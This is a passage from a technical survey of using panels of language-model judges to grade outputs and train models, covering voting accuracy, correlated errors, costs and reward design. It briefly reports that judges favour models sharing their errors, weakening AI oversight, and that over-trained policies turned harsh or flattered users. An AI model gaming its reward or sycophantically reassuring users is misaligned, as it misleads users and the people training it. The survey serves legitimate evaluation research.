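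*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, cites a much larger gain from an earlier study of German exam scripts. In that study, pooling three models with the full grading context raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best member. Agreement was measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. Pooling can help more with marks on a long scale than with yes-or-no verdicts, because one judge's overly high mark can offset another's overly low one.

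### Why the best member is hard to beat

Reese and colleagues suggest that the two weaker judges may have pulled their panel down. A majority vote lets two weak judges overrule a strong one, and this can reduce accuracy even when all three err independently. Suppose the best judge is right with probability p and each of the other two with probability q. The majority is right if both weaker judges are right, or if exactly one of them is right and the best judge is too:

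P = q² + 2q(1 − q)p

This is greater than p only if

p < q² / (q² + (1 − q)²).

If the weaker judges are right 70% of the time, the vote is more accurate than the best judge only when that judge is right less than 84.5% of the time. For example, if the best judge is right 80% of the time, the vote raises accuracy to 82.6%, but if the best judge is right 90% of the time, the vote lowers it to 86.8%. The threshold is lower when the weaker judges tend to make the same mistakes.

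In the advertising test, most of the panel made the same mistake. People liked unlabeled advertisements best late in the answer, before its final part, but seven of the eight judges preferred them after the end. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the position after the end 69% of its preference, compared with 28% for people, where the shares for the four positions add up to 100%.

Ai and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on people's choices for other conversations. It reached 50.54% accuracy on labelled advertisements and 55.76% on unlabelled ones, beating the panel and each individual judge. The comparison was uneven because the trained model had learned how these annotators used the "tie" option, while the others had only a prompt. On unlabelled advertisements, it identified 52.5% of people's ties, while GPT-5.4 identified 3.3%. When people did prefer one version, GPT-5.4 was right slightly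 more often than the trained model, so the trained model's whole advantage over GPT-5.4 in that condition came from ties. Human labels still helped more here than seven extra judges, since voting could not reveal how often people were indifferent.

### Consistency and debate

A panel may be more consistent than its members even if it is no more accurate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a test that measures consistency without human labels. It contains 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and the test counts how often the verdict changes with the order and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, because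 best-of-K selection and GRPO also compare answers from a single model.

Feng and colleagues tested one panel of strong models and one of weaker models. The table shows the share of pairs for which reversing the order changed the verdict.

| Judge or panel | Easy answers | Hard answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best strong member (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Strong panel | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best weaker member (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) | 13.3% | 41.5% |
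| Weaker panel | 11.6% | 40.0% |

Both panels were slightly more consistent than their best member. But the weaker panel was far less consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so combining weak judges did not make up for their weakness. The gains were proportionally smaller on the hard answers, which matter most for training. Across thirteen single judges, Feng and colleagues found that consistency strongly predicted accuracy. Consistency may predict a panel's accuracy less well, because voting can remove random reversals but leave a shared bias in place.

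Debate did worse than voting in the same study. Feng and colleagues ran ChatEval with copies of a single model playing different roles. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the rate of order-dependent verdicts from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy answers and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. With the larger Qwen3-30B, debate raised the rate from 18.0% to 26.1% on easy answers but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the order of speaking did not solve the problem.

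Laddha and colleagues measured accuracy instead of consistency and used a different debate procedure, in which three judges criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every configuration they tried. Earlier work had reported that ChatEval agreed with people more closely than a single judge did, so debate may help on some tasks, but on current evidence separate votes are the safer choice.

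### When a panel mostly follows one judge

In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested whether a panel needed all its members. They asked chatbots questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For the harder questions, experts wrote 5,414 claims that good answers should contain. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 voted on whether each answer contained each claim.

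Shaik and colleagues left out one judge at a time and counted how often the other two agreed. Two judges who agree already have a majority, so the third cannot change the result. The pair agreed on 88.9% of verdicts without Gemini, 86.0% without Claude and 78.0% without GPT-5.4. The researchers kept all three judges because each was needed to break ties on 11% to 22% of verdicts.

However, the same figures show that one judge would have been nearly enough. Whenever three yes-or-no votes are not unanimous, exactly one judge is outvoted. Let g, c and m be the percentages of verdicts on which GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, respectively, were outvoted. Two judges disagree whenever either of them is outvoted, so

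g + c = 11.1, g + m = 14.0 and c + m = 22.0.

Solving these gives about 1.6% for GPT-5.4, 9.6% for Claude and 12.5% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 alone would therefore have matched the panel's verdict about 98% of the time, using a third of the calls.

This happened because the judges differed mainly in strictness. Claude accepted 63.5% of the claims, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Gemini 41.7%. When Claude and Gemini disagreed, GPT-5.4 cast the deciding vote, and it was rarely outvoted. The test compares the judges only with their own majority, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 was appropriately strict.

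### A panel as insurance

Someone who favours panels can reply that nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. GPT-5.4's position in the middle, for example, became clear only after all three judges had voted. On this view, a panel that only ties with its best member is still useful, because it protects the developer from choosing a bad judge. Verga and colleagues make a similar argument from their own results, in which the panel did well in every setting but no single judge was best in all of them.

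The best judge changes with the task. Of Laddha and colleagues' 16 judges, Phi-4 was the most accurate at checking answers but came ninth at scoring conversations, where a version of the same model trained for reasoning came first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive judges on nine sets of human-labelled items, including chemistry answers, essays and dialogues. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best or tied for best on seven sets, GPT-5.6 Luna was best on one and tied for best on another, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was best on one.

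In that study, a developer who used Gemini for everything would have been at most 4.2 percentage points behind the best of the three judges on any set. The largest shortfall would have been 15.7 points with Luna and 14.8 with DeepSeek. A panel could protect against such shortfalls if its other members were good enough to outvote the bad judge.

That condition often fails. On the learner essays, Gemini matched the human label 29.8% of the time and the other two judges about 15%, so the two worse judges could have outvoted the better one. On a set of chatbot replies, the three judges' accuracies ranged from 39.2% to 54.6%, below the 60.0% that always giving the same score would have achieved. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the judges often made the same errors. A panel reduces the risk of relying on one unusually bad judge, but it helps little when most of the available judges are bad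 at the task.

The alternative to a panel is to test candidate judges on a small set of human labels and choose a good one. Suppose one judge is right 75% of the time and another 65%, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of items. With 200 labelled items, the standard error of the measured difference is about 3.8 points, so a ten-point gap will usually be detectable. Detecting a two-point gap with similar confidence would take several thousand labels, but choosing the worse judge would then lower accuracy by only two points. The labels also show whether any of the judges is good enough, which can't be determined from agreement within a panel.

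### A worked budget

Whether to buy extra judges or human labels depends largely on the price of the judges. When Verga and colleagues ran their test, GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The three members of their panel together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100,000 verdicts, each with 1,500 tokens of input and 100 tokens of output, would cost $1,800 with GPT-4 Turbo and $230 with the panel.

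*AsymmetryZero* (2026) gives more recent costs for panels of five models that judge one rubric criterion at a time. A panel of frontier models cost $0.064 per criterion and a panel of compact models cost $0.0019, but the two panels' decisions were not equivalent. The table shows the cost of judging 100,000 criteria at these rates, assuming that each member accounts for one-fifth of its panel's cost.

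| Option | Cost of 100,000 verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | $1,800 |
| Panel of three small models (2024) | $230 |
| Average member of that panel | $77 |
| Panel of five frontier models (2026) | $6,400 |
| Average member of that panel | $1,280 |
| Panel of five compact models (2026) | $190 |

The compact panel costs about a seventh as much as one frontier judge, which is close to the saving Verga and colleagues reported. But a panel of frontier models costs five times as much as one of its judges does on average, and the tests above give little reason to expect the panel to beat its best member.

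Judges on the same panel can also differ widely in price. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about eleven times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and five times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A developer already paying for Gemini could have added both of the others for 29% more.

Feng and colleagues' estimates imply that a human verdict on a pair of long answers costs about $4.20. Replacing the panel of three small models with one of its members would save $153, enough for only 36 human verdicts. That is too few to choose a judge with much confidence, so paying the extra $153 for the panel is a reasonable way to guard against choosing a poor one. Replacing the frontier panel with one average member would save $5,120, enough for about 1,200 verdicts. A developer would probably do better to spend that money on human verdicts and then use the judge that agrees with them best.

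## How overlapping mistakes shrink a panel

A panel can correct one judge's mistake only when enough of the other judges get the item right. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9%. With overlap typical of language models, both are wrong on about 17%. That means that when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time, so the second vote adds much less than it seems to.

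### The effective number of votes

Survey statisticians face this problem when they interview several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* covers a formula for how many independent people such a sample is equivalent to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, applies the same formula to language-model judges.

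Record each verdict as 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Assume that these errors have the same variance σ² for every judge, and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the average of k judges' errors then contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

(kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²) / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

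n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of k judges has k effective votes when φ = 0 and only one when φ = 1. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges on one dataset, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At the same correlation, five judges would have 1.95 effective votes and a hundred would have 2.52. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so a panel with this correlation cannot exceed about 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it has.

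The formula measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the judges are. Nine judges that flip coins have nine effective votes, because their errors are independent, but their majority is right only half the time. The formula also describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the most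 common human one. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of preference judgments in which every pair has a correct choice.

To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then used these rates to simulate each judge's vote independently of the others, and took the majority.

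| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three inference datasets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the judges had made independent errors. The panel beat its best judge only on MNLI, where it got two more items right per thousand.

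All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A developer who trusts unanimous verdicts and sends only split ones to human reviewers would therefore miss many of the panel's mistakes.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the MNLI panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, though the experiment did not examine the reasoning itself.

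Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On MNLI, the correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 for the OpenAI pair and about 0.44 for the Meta pair, compared with an average of 0.39 across families. The three most similar pairs all came from different families: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the resulting seven-judge panel was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the 2.09 of an average panel that size. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where correlations were 0.11 higher within families than across them.

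Other ways of combining the judges' votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires correct labels, raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid-Skene recovered 10.5% of the lost accuracy on AlphaNLI but did worse than a majority vote on MNLI. Weights based on the judges' error correlations recovered 21% of the lost accuracy on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

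Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. This claim is stronger than the formula supports, because the effective number describes an average with equal weights. Unequal weights can in principle do better when some pairs overlap much less than others, as Gemini and Llama 4 Scout did (0.16). The RewardBench result suggests that unequal weights can help, but the AlphaNLI result shows that the right weights are hard to estimate. Kohli did not test CARE, which models hidden influences that affect several judges at once.

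### How far the result holds

Judges' errors overlap whenever some items are harder than others, even if the judges have nothing else in common. To measure this effect, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains only a small part of the overlap.

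However, three difficulty levels are a coarse control, and human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. With ten levels, the share of the MNLI shortfall that difficulty explained rose from 6.8% to 13.5%, and on one dataset it reached about a third. A finer measure would probably explain more. The cause of the shared mistakes doesn't change the panel's accuracy, but it affects how to fix them. Judges with different training might avoid a mistake that comes from common training data, but they can't settle an item that lacks the necessary information.

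Some of the shared mistakes are also debatable. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of about 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation for the shared mistakes, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The panel also did worst on RewardBench, where the correct choices are fixed.

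RewardBench is also the only one of the four tests that resembles the comparisons used in AI feedback. The other three are classification tasks, and none of the four involves scoring on a scale or against a rubric. Judges' scoring errors may overlap more or less than their errors in choosing a label.

Kohli also reports that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the judges. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of a hundred, treating the annotators as interchangeable, so the figures don't measure how much the errors of ten particular people would overlap. The pooled labels also determined which answer counted as correct. And because random slips raise the effective number of votes, people could score higher simply by being less careful.

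The comparison with the best judge has a different weakness, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify that judge, and the best judge on one dataset wasn't always the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points below the panel. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time. A developer with no labels would have done better with the panel than with most single judges, even though the panel had two effective votes.

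A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models, with three prompts each, check whether product descriptions supported claims such as "the colour is silver". The 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, but their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single combination.

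Part of this lead comes from how the Amazon researchers built the reference labels. A program generated each item with an intended label, and the researchers accepted that label without human review if the panel agreed with it, which happened on 89% of items. On those items, a dissenting judge could be marked wrong but the panel could not. An expert's check of 400 of them implies that the panel made uncounted mistakes on about 2.1% of the whole dataset. Subtracting these lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.1%. If the best judge was right on half of the items with uncounted mistakes, its accuracy would stay at 92.1% and the panel's lead would shrink to one point. The effective number summarises the average overlap between judges, but whether a panel beats its best member depends on whether the other judges are right where that judge is wrong.

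### Matching the majority or the spread of opinion

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three inference datasets. Measured against the most common human label, the panel was worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine-judge panel was worth on each dataset.

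Higher correlations between the judges' errors explain these results. Solving the formula for the average correlation gives 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in Kohli's panel. Newer models may make more similar mistakes, but this comparison can't establish that, because the larger panel also had up to five models from one developer.

The most common label doesn't show how people divided. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third. If all the judges on a panel choose the first label, the panel makes no error by the majority standard. But as an estimate of the spread of opinion, its answer of 100%, 0% and 0% has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.

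Li and colleagues express such errors in human labels. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the shares of people who choose each label, an estimate from m randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of

(1 − h₁² − h₂² − h₃²) / m.

In the example this is 0.54/m, so the unanimous panel does about as well as 0.54/0.26 = 2.1 people. If 90% of the judges had chosen the first label and 10% the second, the squared error would be 0.14 and the panel would do about as well as 3.9 people.

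The 32 judges were worth an average of 2.3 human labels per item on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a slightly different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 human labels.

These figures are compatible with the two effective votes because the units differ. An effective vote is one vote from an independent judge as accurate as those on the panel, while a human label is one randomly chosen person's opinion. A panel can therefore be good at finding the majority's answer but a poor substitute for asking five people when a developer wants to know how divided opinion is.

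Li and colleagues also measured how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, and found the panel as varied as 4.2 to 6.5 people. But judges can be wrong in many different ways without their errors cancelling out. Among AlphaNLI panels of the same size, the rankings by variety and by closeness to human opinion had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.42. On MNLI the correlation was at least 0.96.

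### Choosing members that differ

A developer who tries to reduce overlap by choosing the judges that disagree most is likely to choose weak ones, because inaccurate models disagree with others more often. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, studied votes among 20 to 30 models on each of three question-answering benchmarks. One common measure of diversity correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average inaccuracy. Three-model votes beat their strongest member in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of the possible panels on the three benchmarks, although other members often correctly answered questions that the strongest one got wrong. The models were answering questions, not judging, but the same problem arises when choosing judges.

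Li and colleagues looked for panels with more varied errors but required accuracy to rise as well. For each of their four datasets, they started with the five and then the seven most accurate judges. They tried every replacement of one or two members and, among the panels that were more accurate than the original, chose the one with the most varied errors. In all eight cases, variety rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements also brought the panel's votes closer to the spread of human opinion.

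The replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. On SNLI, the five most accurate judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.1 and two Qwen models. The procedure replaced Gemini, the most accurate, and one of the Qwen models with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 30th, and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last. The new panel was 0.25 points more accurate than the old one.

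A weak judge can improve a strong panel because a vote matters only when the other votes are close. With five judges and two possible answers, the fifth vote decides the result only when the other four are tied. A judge that is right in those cases is more useful than one that is more accurate overall but right mainly when the others already agree.

The accuracy gains are less certain than the gains in variety. Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to choose each panel from thousands of candidates and to measure it. A gain of 0.1 points is one item, and some candidates would look slightly better by luck. When they repeated the search on the full inference datasets with a partly different set of judges, variety again rose by 24% to 48%, but accuracy rose by only 0.03 to 0.26 points. On AlphaNLI, even the ranking of panels by variety was unstable. The rankings from two halves of the items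 had a correlation of at most 0.55. A developer who tries this should choose the panel on one set of human labels and test it on another.

Limiting the panel to one judge per developer is easier because it needs no labels, but it achieves much less. Among nine-judge panels, it left variety unchanged on MNLI and raised it by about 2% on the other two inference datasets. It may still be worthwhile for fairness, because Awuni and colleagues found that judges can favour outputs from their own model family, and several judges from one family could each vote for that family's outputs.

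Using different models diversifies a panel more than using different prompts. In Scarinci and colleagues' test, errors correlated at 0.53 when the same model used different prompts and at 0.34 when the models differed. Three-judge panels made up of different models sharing one prompt were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels made up of one model with three prompts.

### Why models make the same mistakes

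*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong answer, using data from more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, models matched 60% of the time, while random picks would match a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

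Models from the same company made more matching errors, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. Sharing a company was associated with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in matching errors. A rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 points, and the effect was stronger when the other model was also accurate. Models sold by different companies can also make nearly the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

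Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

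where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, so two models that are both wrong count as similar only to the extent that they favour the same wrong answer. Across 130 models, similarity between different developers' models rose with accuracy on both benchmarks that Goel and colleagues examined.

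Both studies may overstate how much models' reasoning is converging. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may favour these for good reason. If the answer key is wrong, models that give the true answer would also be counted as sharing a mistake. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explained their trend and found only slightly higher similarity on the hardest ones.

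Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, is a likely cause of the similarity. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among other models. In a small comparison, a Falcon model's similarity to Meta and Mistral models of about the same size was 0.02 to 0.04 before instruction tuning and 0.16 to 0.17 after. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data.

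Architecture seems to matter less. Most language models are transformers, but one Falcon model uses a different design called Mamba. Its instruction-tuned version was less similar to the Meta and Mistral models (about 0.06) than Falcon's own transformer was. It was more similar to that transformer (0.11), perhaps because the two Falcon models shared more of their training. With only one Mamba model, this is weak evidence either way.

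*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests shared internet text as another possible cause. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are not comparable with the correlations between judges, because even good forecasters are wrong together when something unlikely happens.

Judges can also overrate models that make the same mistakes they do. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-form answers from 39 models without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67%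 of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. If all the judges on a panel share a misconception with the policy, they will all accept answers that contain it, and training can reinforce the mistake.

### What could make judges differ

Adding one judge whose errors are uncorrelated with the others' would help more than adding any number of similar judges. Kohli's nine judges on MNLI have 2.18 effective votes. A tenth judge with the usual correlation of 0.391 would raise the total to 2.21, while an uncorrelated tenth judge would raise it to 2.62, above the limit for an unlimited number of similar judges. Giving the uncorrelated judge more weight would raise the total further. Because that judge adds one independent vote to the panel's 2.18, its best share of the total weight is 1/3.18, or about 31%, which would bring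 the total to 3.18 effective votes.

This calculation assumes that the new judge is as accurate as the others and that no item is hard for everyone, so the actual gain would be smaller. Kohli suggests looking for such judges among people, models with different architectures and models with specialist training, but tested none of these.

Training a judge on human labels for the task is promising because instruction tuning may be one source of the overlap, and a judge trained on such labels beat the panel in Ai and colleagues' advertising test. Another option is to give judges different evidence. For a coding task, one judge could run the program while another reads it, since a bug that looks harmless in the code might show up when the program runs. A developer can check whether either change has worked by collecting a few hundred human labels and comparing the judges' errors. In Kohli's data,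 the estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 to 300 items.

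## Using a panel's scores to train a model

A panel can label preference pairs before training begins, filter out disputed examples, score outputs while the policy is learning, or write verdicts with reasoning that are used to train a single judge to imitate it. In Constitutional AI, an early example, the panel was one model given many different instructions.

### Sixteen principles, one judge

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for choosing between two responses, such as picking the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. For each pair of responses, a program drew one principle at random and put it in the judge's prompt. The judge labelled 182,831 pairs. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons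 of helpfulness.

The judge assessed each pair once, under one principle, so no vote took place. The verdicts were combined when the reward model was trained on many similar pairs judged under different principles. Each label was a probability, not a plain "A" or "B". If 12 of the 16 principles lead the judge to prefer a certain kind of response with probability 0.8, and the other four with probability 0.3, the reward model's loss is lowest when it predicts the average, 0.675. That kind of response then scores log(0.675/0.325) = 0.73 points higher than the alternative. If every label used the same principle, the gap would be 1.39 for any of the 12 principles and −0.85 for any of the other four.

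Bai and colleagues observed that varying the principles made the reward model "notably more robust" than using one principle throughout, but they did not measure the size of the gain. In an earlier stage of training, where the model revised its own responses according to the principles, adding principles did not raise harmlessness scores, though it made the revisions more varied.

Probabilities also worked much better as labels than all-or-nothing judgments. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40% and 60%. This limited the score gap implied by any label to 0.41 points and kept the policy from learning more extreme responses. Policies that trained for too long still became overly harsh or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

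### Labelling and filtering before training

Even small improvements in labels may be worth paying for. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from the same judge, using a different version of its prompt for each. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time for the first policy and 78.0% for the second, and the second policy was noticeably better.

In a typical offline setup, one judge does all the labelling. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b scored several responses to each prompt from 1 to 10. The developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and, for most data, kept the pair only if the top score was above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. With a panel, developers can also test whether different judges choose the same response.

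In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) used that test to build a reward model for grammar correction. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 compared corrections of the same sentence, and the researchers kept only the 2,400 pairs on which all three agreed. On a separate set of human-labelled pairs, unanimous verdicts were right 83.1% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the best single judge and 79.0% for a majority vote. But the 83.1% covers only pairs on which the judges agreed, where any one of them would have given the same label, so the panel improved the dataset only by selecting clearer pairs.

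A human check fits this reading. Four annotators looked at 50 pairs that the filter had kept and 50 that it had discarded. At least three of the four agreed on the better correction for 31 of the kept pairs and 19 of the discarded ones. When the annotators agreed, the judges chose the same correction for 24 of the 31 kept pairs and 11 of the 19 discarded ones. This sample is too small to show that the kept labels are more accurate.

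Discarding disputed pairs also removes the difficult comparisons, from which a reward model might learn the most. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a compromise in which two judges screen each preference pair. The developers keep a pair if both judges approve it and give it adequate scores, drop it if both reject it, and review it by hand if they disagree.

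In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) filtered far more aggressively. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote 54,236 responses, and three copies of Qwen3-8B scored each one from 1 to 10, one copy for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A response counted as good if all three scores were at least 7 and as bad if all three were at most 4. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could lower every score by up to 0.15. Yao and colleagues also limited the variance of the scores, which left 1,871 responses (3.45%). They trained the Mistral model on these with KTO, a method similar to DPO that needs a good-or-bad label for each response instead of pairs of responses.

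The table shows the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training data | Responses kept | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 7.41 |
| No filter | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| One judge | 12,847 | 7.12 |
| Two judges | 5,203 | 7.22 |
| Three judges | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Three judges and the flaw-finder | 1,871 | 7.50 |

Going from one judge to three added 0.12 points and still left the model worse than it was before training. The flaw-finder removed only 172 more responses but added 0.26 points. The variance limit is also puzzling, because three scores between 7 and 10 have a variance of at most 2, or 3 under the sample formula, so a limit of 2.5 should rarely reject a response that has passed the other rules. Yet Yao and colleagues report that 4,297 responses would have remained without the limit.

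The same procedure lowered a Llama model's score from 7.85 to 7.80, so the evidence for this filter comes mostly from one model. The Mistral model's score on mathematics questions also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness judge penalised long derivations. When judges apply different criteria, they may disagree because an answer is better in one respect and worse in another, and the filter removes such answers.

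### How RaRE scores outputs during training

In reinforcement learning without a reward model, the judges have to score every new output. Their scores also have to differ within each group of outputs, because under GRPO a group whose outputs all get the same reward gives the policy no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the share of such groups as one measure of a judge's usefulness. A single judge with a five-point scale will produce many ties. Averaging two judges' scores allows half points, and computing scores from the probabilities the judges assign to each rating allows almost any value.

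RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles) does this and also makes use of the judges' disagreements. Liu, Harrington and colleagues at UC Berkeley introduced it in October 2026 in *Judging the Judges*, a different work from the two studies of that name discussed earlier. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes eight outputs for each prompt. Two judges see the prompt, an output and its rubric, and each gives the output one overall rating from 1 to 5. The reward then takes five steps:

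1. Read the probability that judge j assigned to each rating k, and rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1. Call them p_j(k).
2. Compute the judge's expected rating, E_j = Σ k · p_j(k), and its variance, V_j = Σ (k − E_j)² · p_j(k).
3. Compute the judge's confidence, c_j = 1 / (1 + V_j).
4. Average the expected ratings, weighted by confidence, and divide by 5: r = (1/5) · Σ c_j E_j / Σ c_j.
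5. Measure disagreement as d = (highest E_j − lowest E_j) / 4. If d exceeds a threshold τ, replace r with the average reward of the group's undisputed outputs.

The last step masks disputed outputs. Under GRPO, the mask sets their advantage to zero, so the update makes them neither more nor less likely.

Suppose the two judges rate an output as follows.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected rating | Variance | Confidence |
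|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Judge B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The weighted average is (0.92 × 4.1 + 0.67 × 3.1) / (0.92 + 0.67) = 3.68, so the reward is 0.74. A plain average would give a reward of 0.72. The disagreement is (4.1 − 3.1) / 4 = 0.25, which is below τ = 0.30, so the output keeps its reward. If Judge B's expected rating were 2.8, the disagreement would be 0.325 and RaRE would mask the output.

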